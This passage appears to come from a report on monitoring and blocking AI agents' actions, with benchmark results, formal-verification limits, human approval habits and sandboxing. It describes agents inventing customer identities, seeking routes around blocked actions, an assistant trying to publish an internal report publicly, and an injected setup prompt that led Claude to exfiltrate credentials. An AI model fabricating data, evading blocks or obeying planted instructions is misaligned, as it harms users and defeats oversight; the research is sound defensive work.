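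The water-tank shield is a small example. Its world model describes the possible water flows, its specification is the four-part rule, and its proof comes from computing the winning region. Ray counts rule checkers such as AgentSpec and Agent-C as part of the same programme, although they have no world model beyond the facts and history they check.

The main argument for the proposal is that tests only show what a system did in the situations somebody tried, and a capable system may behave differently when it recognises a test. A proof covers every situation in the world model. People relying on the proof also don't have to trust the AI that wrote it, because a small, simple program can check even a proof that was very hard to find.

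Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, so its conclusions apply to the physical world only as far as the model used in the proof matches that world. The dangers that worry people most, such as an engineered disease, involve human bodies and societies. Nobody can model these in enough detail, or measure their current state accurately enough, to prove much about them.

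The specification is open to a similar objection, since nobody has a mathematical definition of harm. Even narrower requirements are hard to translate into temporal logic, and Dantas and colleagues found no study that got the error rate below 10% for open-ended tasks. They warn that a verifier working from a wrong specification can classify a dangerous plan as safe, which may be worse than having no verifier if people then stop looking for problems.

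Supporters of the proposal reply that a world model can allow for a range of possibilities, as the tank's model does, rather than predict exactly what will happen. If something happens outside that range, a monitor can switch the system to a safe fallback. They add that the specification for a system with a narrow job needs to cover only the rules for that job, not all human values.

These replies are convincing for a water tank and fairly convincing for an assistant whose payment tool has a fixed cap, but much less so for an agent with a shell and an internet connection. A model that covers everything a script might do would rule out nearly every script, while a less complete model would no longer support a guarantee. The company with the production database can avoid this choice by proving a narrower claim. If its storage service keeps deleted records for 30 days and the agent can't change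 that, the proof has to cover only the storage service, not what the agent's scripts will do.

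## What happens after an action is blocked

When a monitor blocks an AI assistant's transfer to the wrong plumber, the right plumber still needs to be paid. The assistant may correct the account number, propose the same transfer again, give up, or look for a way to pay that the monitor doesn't cover. The monitor's usefulness depends on what the assistant does next, which developers can influence through the monitor's response.

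### Ways to respond

The monitor can end the run, as Schneider's monitors do. This prevents further violations but can leave work half done, for example if the assistant has paid somebody but has not yet sent the confirmation.

A monitor or shield can also replace a blocked action with a safe one. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a driving agent that brakes when none of its proposed manoeuvres passes a safety check. An office assistant has no comparable fallback that would still complete a task such as paying an invoice, but software can sometimes repair the blocked call. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a rule checker with a program that searches for a small edit the rules permit. If an account has spent 60 dollars of a 100-dollar budget and the agent proposes spending 70, the program can suggest 40, provided the task allows a smaller amount.

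Sankar and colleagues tried the repair program on recordings of customer-service tasks. It found a permitted edit for 88 of the 252 calls that were blocked because of the values in them, typically in 2 milliseconds. Most of the edits sent a refund to the original payment method. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent in the recording later made the same edit itself, and it completed 16 of those tasks, compared with 7 of the other 66. The edits therefore seem sensible, but no agent has yet received one during a task.

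More often, the monitor returns a refusal and the agent tries again. In Claude Code's auto mode, the refusal includes the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without trying to get around the block. Anthropic says this makes false blocks tolerable, since each one usually leads to a single retry. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user, or ends the run if nobody is there to ask.

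### Safe success

A task is a *safe success* if the agent completes it correctly and breaks no rule on the way. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, calculate the rate over *n* runs as

safe success rate = (1/*n*) Σ *R*ᵢ(1 − *V*ᵢ)

where *R*ᵢ is 1 if run *i* ends in the correct state and 0 otherwise, and *V*ᵢ is 1 if the run contains a violation and 0 otherwise. An *unsafe success* reaches the correct state but breaks a rule along the way.

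The number of blocked actions is a poor substitute for this measure. An assistant that proposes a forbidden transfer ten times and then gives up is blocked ten times and never completes the payment, while one that corrects its mistake after the first refusal is blocked once and completes the task safely. Sankar and colleagues found that a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, made 271 blocked calls, many of them repeats, when refusals gave no reason. When refusals gave a reason, it made 144, and its task success rose from 66.9% to 72.7%. The rule checker was equally strict in both cases.

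A low rate of successful attacks can also be misleading if the agent can no longer do most ordinary tasks. In a separate test, Sankar and colleagues let agents read data but not change it. The success rate of attacks in which the user asked for something harmful fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, because most of them required a change. Ordinary telecom tasks rarely required changes, and their success rate stayed at about 75%.

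### A trial in which blocking barely helped

Sah and colleagues ran 2,970 episodes of τ-bench, a customer-service simulation, with two small open-weight models. They compared an ordinary agent with one that also had a planner and a judge. The same model played all the roles. In one version the judge looked for general mistakes, and in another it also received the shop's or airline's rules. When the judge rejected an action, the agent could revise it, but after three rejections the harness accepted the last proposal anyway.

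| Model and tasks | Success, no judge | Safe success, no judge | Success, judge with rules | Safe success, judge with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The paper also reports that the judge intercepted up to 94.1% of violations. The introduction describes this as a share of episodes, but the calculation counts proposed actions. An agent can therefore still break a rule in an episode after the judge has intercepted several of its proposals.

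Made-up identifiers were the main cause of the low rate of safe success. The judge didn't cause it, since the table shows that the rate was already close to zero without one. In one retail task, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The lookup worked, and the agent completed the task using an identity the customer had never given. An audit program found made-up identifiers in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail episodes.

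The judge's 94% interception rate is hard to reconcile with the number of episodes that contained a violation. The judge and the audit were probably looking for different things. Sah and colleagues note that a model reading text has trouble telling whether an identifier came from an earlier tool result. They suggest having a program reject any identifier that didn't, though they haven't tested this. The audit may also be unusually strict, since Kamath and colleagues found that other open-weight models followed the rules in 37.8% of cases on the same benchmark.

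Agents also rarely recovered from a rejection. Sah and colleagues report recovery rates from nearly zero to 21%, although there is little evidence for the lowest figure. After the judge rejected an action on safety grounds, GPT-OSS-20B completed 8 of 25 airline tasks and none of 3 retail tasks. More attempts would hardly have helped, because agents that were rejected three times had usually received the same objection each time.

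With the added components, the system used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the small pieces of text that models process and companies charge for. Sah and colleagues call this increase the "verifier tax", but part of it came from the planner.

### A trial in which blocking helped

Reddy and colleagues got a much more encouraging result on τ²-bench, a later version of the same benchmark. They put four short programs in front of the airline's tools. Each program read the proposed call and the booking database, then allowed the call or rejected it with a reason.

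GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs. When Reddy and colleagues repeated the experiment with 750 new runs on the same tasks, it rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, completing 26% of tasks on all five attempts, up from 8%. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers didn't repeat that test, and the true gain could be close to zero.

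Most of GPT-4o mini's improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a check blocked something. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be due to chance.

The checks varied greatly in quality. Reddy and colleagues compared each block with the correct solution to the task:

| Check | Blocks | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|
| The booking is eligible for cancellation | 161 | 161 |
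| The agent has read the record before changing it | 90 | 70 |
| The baggage change follows the allowance rules | 42 | 2 |
| The number of passengers stays the same | 9 | 9 |

The cancellation check produced most of the benefit. In one task, a customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. The agent handled this correctly in 16 of 16 runs with the checks on, and in at most 1 of 16 without them. The check reads the facts from the database, so the customer's false claims can't affect it. The baggage check blocked 40 legitimate changes and stopped only 2 bad ones.

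### Why the results differ

The trials measured different things. Reddy and colleagues counted a run as successful if the database ended in the correct state, and didn't check how the agent got there. But this can't fully explain the different results, because the judge in Sah and colleagues' trial made almost no difference by that measure either.

The rule of accepting an action after three rejections also explains little. Only 28 of 1,980 episodes with a judge reached that limit. When Sah and colleagues recalculated the results counting those episodes as failures, the number of successes fell by only one.

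The type of checker probably matters more. A small model had to notice its own mistakes by reading the conversation, whereas Reddy and colleagues' code looked up the relevant facts and was right every time for cancellations.

The two trials also differ in what a block could accomplish. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, so a forbidden cancellation leaves the database wrong and usually makes the run fail. If the customer isn't entitled to a cancellation, blocking it may be all the task needs. But an agent blocked after making up a customer's identity still has to ask for the real details and start again.

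A control experiment supports this explanation. The retail tools in τ²-bench already refuse many forbidden requests, so extra checks add little. Success fell from 40 of 64 runs to 37 with the extra checks, mostly because a programming error blocked some corrected requests.

A developer can therefore expect code checks to improve task success when the tools don't enforce the rules themselves, the relevant facts are in a database, and the checks are accurate. Even then, some agents won't recover after an action is blocked. In one airline task, GPT-4o mini kept running into the same rejection and failed all five times.

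### Does a reason help?

Reddy and colleagues' checks always gave a reason, so some of the improvement may have come from the explanation rather than the block. Sankar and colleagues tested refusals with and without an explanation. Their agents completed 72.7% of tasks with no rule checker, 68.9% with one that only refused, and 70.9% with one that named the broken rule and gave a hint. The drop from no checker to bare refusals was statistically significant, but the difference between bare and explained refusals was not.

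Giving reasons had a clearer effect on whether agents eventually carried out the blocked action. They later met the missing requirement and carried it out in 9.1% of cases when given reasons, compared with 5.5% after bare refusals. Both figures are low partly because the rules forbid some actions under any circumstances, and agents are right to abandon those.

*MetaPermit* (2026) compared three responses to a blocked action in 70 simulated attacks: a full reason, a generic refusal and no message. The full reason worked best, and agents that received it still completed the user's task in half of the cases where a block occurred. It also reduced repeated violations, although 56% of the agents still triggered another block. No attack succeeded with the full reason, so telling the agent which rule it broke didn't help the attackers in this test.

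An agent may also need help finding another way to finish its task. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, studied what agents do when a required safety step fails, such as scanning a file before uploading it. In 864 runs, they compared no enforcement, blocking alone, and blocking with help finding a permitted alternative. All 97 violations happened in the runs without enforcement. Adding help raised one model's rate of safe completion by 22.2 percentage points when a service had failed, but the benefit varied between models.

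A blocked agent may try an alternative that is also unwanted. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, refused several permission requests, but the agent continued by another approach. The person couldn't tell whether it had stayed within the limit they had tried to set. In an incident inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the second attempt, which a monitor covering only the internal drive would have missed.

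### Why recordings can't predict the effect of blocking

Ray proves that testing a monitor on recordings of an agent working without one can fail to show how well the monitor works, no matter how many recordings there are. The proof uses two imaginary systems that each propose two actions.

In both systems, the first action breaks a rule with probability *q*. The judge gives every action the same score, so it is no help in telling good actions from bad. If the monitor allows the first action, the second is always harmless. If it blocks the first action, the systems behave differently:

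- System A proposes a harmless second action.
- System B proposes a second action that breaks a rule with probability *p*.

System A could be an assistant that asks the user what to do when a monitor blocks a payment, and system B one that looks for another way to pay. Recordings made without a monitor look the same for both, because no payment is blocked in them.

Suppose the developer wants no violations at all. The monitor then has to block the first action in both systems. It can let system A continue, but it has to block system B's second action too. The average number of harmless actions it blocks per run is

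system A: 1 − *q*

system B: (1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)

With *q* at 10% and *p* at 50%, that is 0.9 for system A and 1.4 for system B. The developer has to run the agent with the monitor switched on to find out which figure applies, because it can't be determined by analyzing the recordings or the judge's accuracy on them.

### What happened when Ray switched the monitor on

Ray did this with a small agent, Qwen2.5 7B, on AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions. The agent went through 949 runs without a monitor and the same number with each of two judges:

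| | No monitor | 7-billion-parameter judge | 3-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls blocked | 0% | 12% | 78% |
| Successful attacks | 45 | 30 | 4 |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The table shows that a monitor can obstruct much of an agent's work while stopping attacks. In the office tasks, the smaller judge blocked 85% of calls and cut task success from 26.4% to 16.3%, even though no attack succeeded without a monitor. The table doesn't show that smaller judges are stricter, because this one also had a lower threshold for blocking.

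Some of the protection came simply from blocking many calls. If the monitor had blocked calls at random, at the same rate in each group of tasks, about 14 attacks would have succeeded instead of 45. This assumes that each attack depends on one call and that the agent doesn't try again. With the judge, only 4 succeeded, but much of that reduction required no skill at recognising attacks. The larger judge's reduction to 30 could be due to chance.

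Ray also reran 389 of the tasks to compare each one with and without the monitor. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the monitor and 5 succeeded only with it. With the larger judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray attributes the attacks that succeeded only with the monitor to the agent changing course after a block. Some of them may be ordinary variation, since the number of successful attacks without a monitor also fell from 45 to 38 between the two experiments on the same tasks.

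### Asking a person

A person can supply facts that no monitor has, such as whether the plumber has really changed banks. But Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code's users approved 97% of permission requests, slightly more than the 93% it had reported earlier. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. They may read plans more carefully, though people can also reject a plan because they want the work done differently.

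People can approve most of an agent's requests without trusting it. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a tool that treats them as a lasting preference could give the agent more freedom than the user wants. Fatigue could also explain why paid testers in an Anthropic study stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on.

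Many requests are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent proceed without asking. In 31, the request didn't show what the command would do. For instance, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in the file.

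Asking the user doesn't help if an attacker has already fooled them. In an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt that looked like ordinary setup instructions into Claude Code. The prompt told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network connections would reliably have prevented this.

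### Asking less often

Such limits also reduce the number of permission requests. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that commands inside Claude Code's sandbox run without approval, and that the user gets a request only when a command needs something outside it. Anthropic found that this cut permission requests by 84%.

OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, combines a sandbox with a judge. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from the company's own use:

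| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Went to the judge | 720 |
| The judge approved | 713 |
| The judge refused, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| The judge refused, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Only 3 of the 720 actions outside the sandbox interrupted someone, whereas all of them would have without the judge. This benefit depends on the judge being right about the 713 actions it approved. In tests with synthetic examples, it let through about 10% of overeager actions.

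Users who get no such help often reduce the number of approval requests themselves. About half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without approval, and many of those rules would allow almost any program to run. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that permanent approvals like these quietly widen what an agent can do, whereas a correctly configured sandbox keeps the limit fixed. Users can also approve a plan once instead of approving each step, but the agent may then depart from it.

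Users seem to supervise differently as they gain experience. Anthropic found that experienced users let Claude act without approval about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt it more often while it is working. Supervising this way takes less effort than reading every request, but the user has to notice the problem before the assistant does something irreversible.
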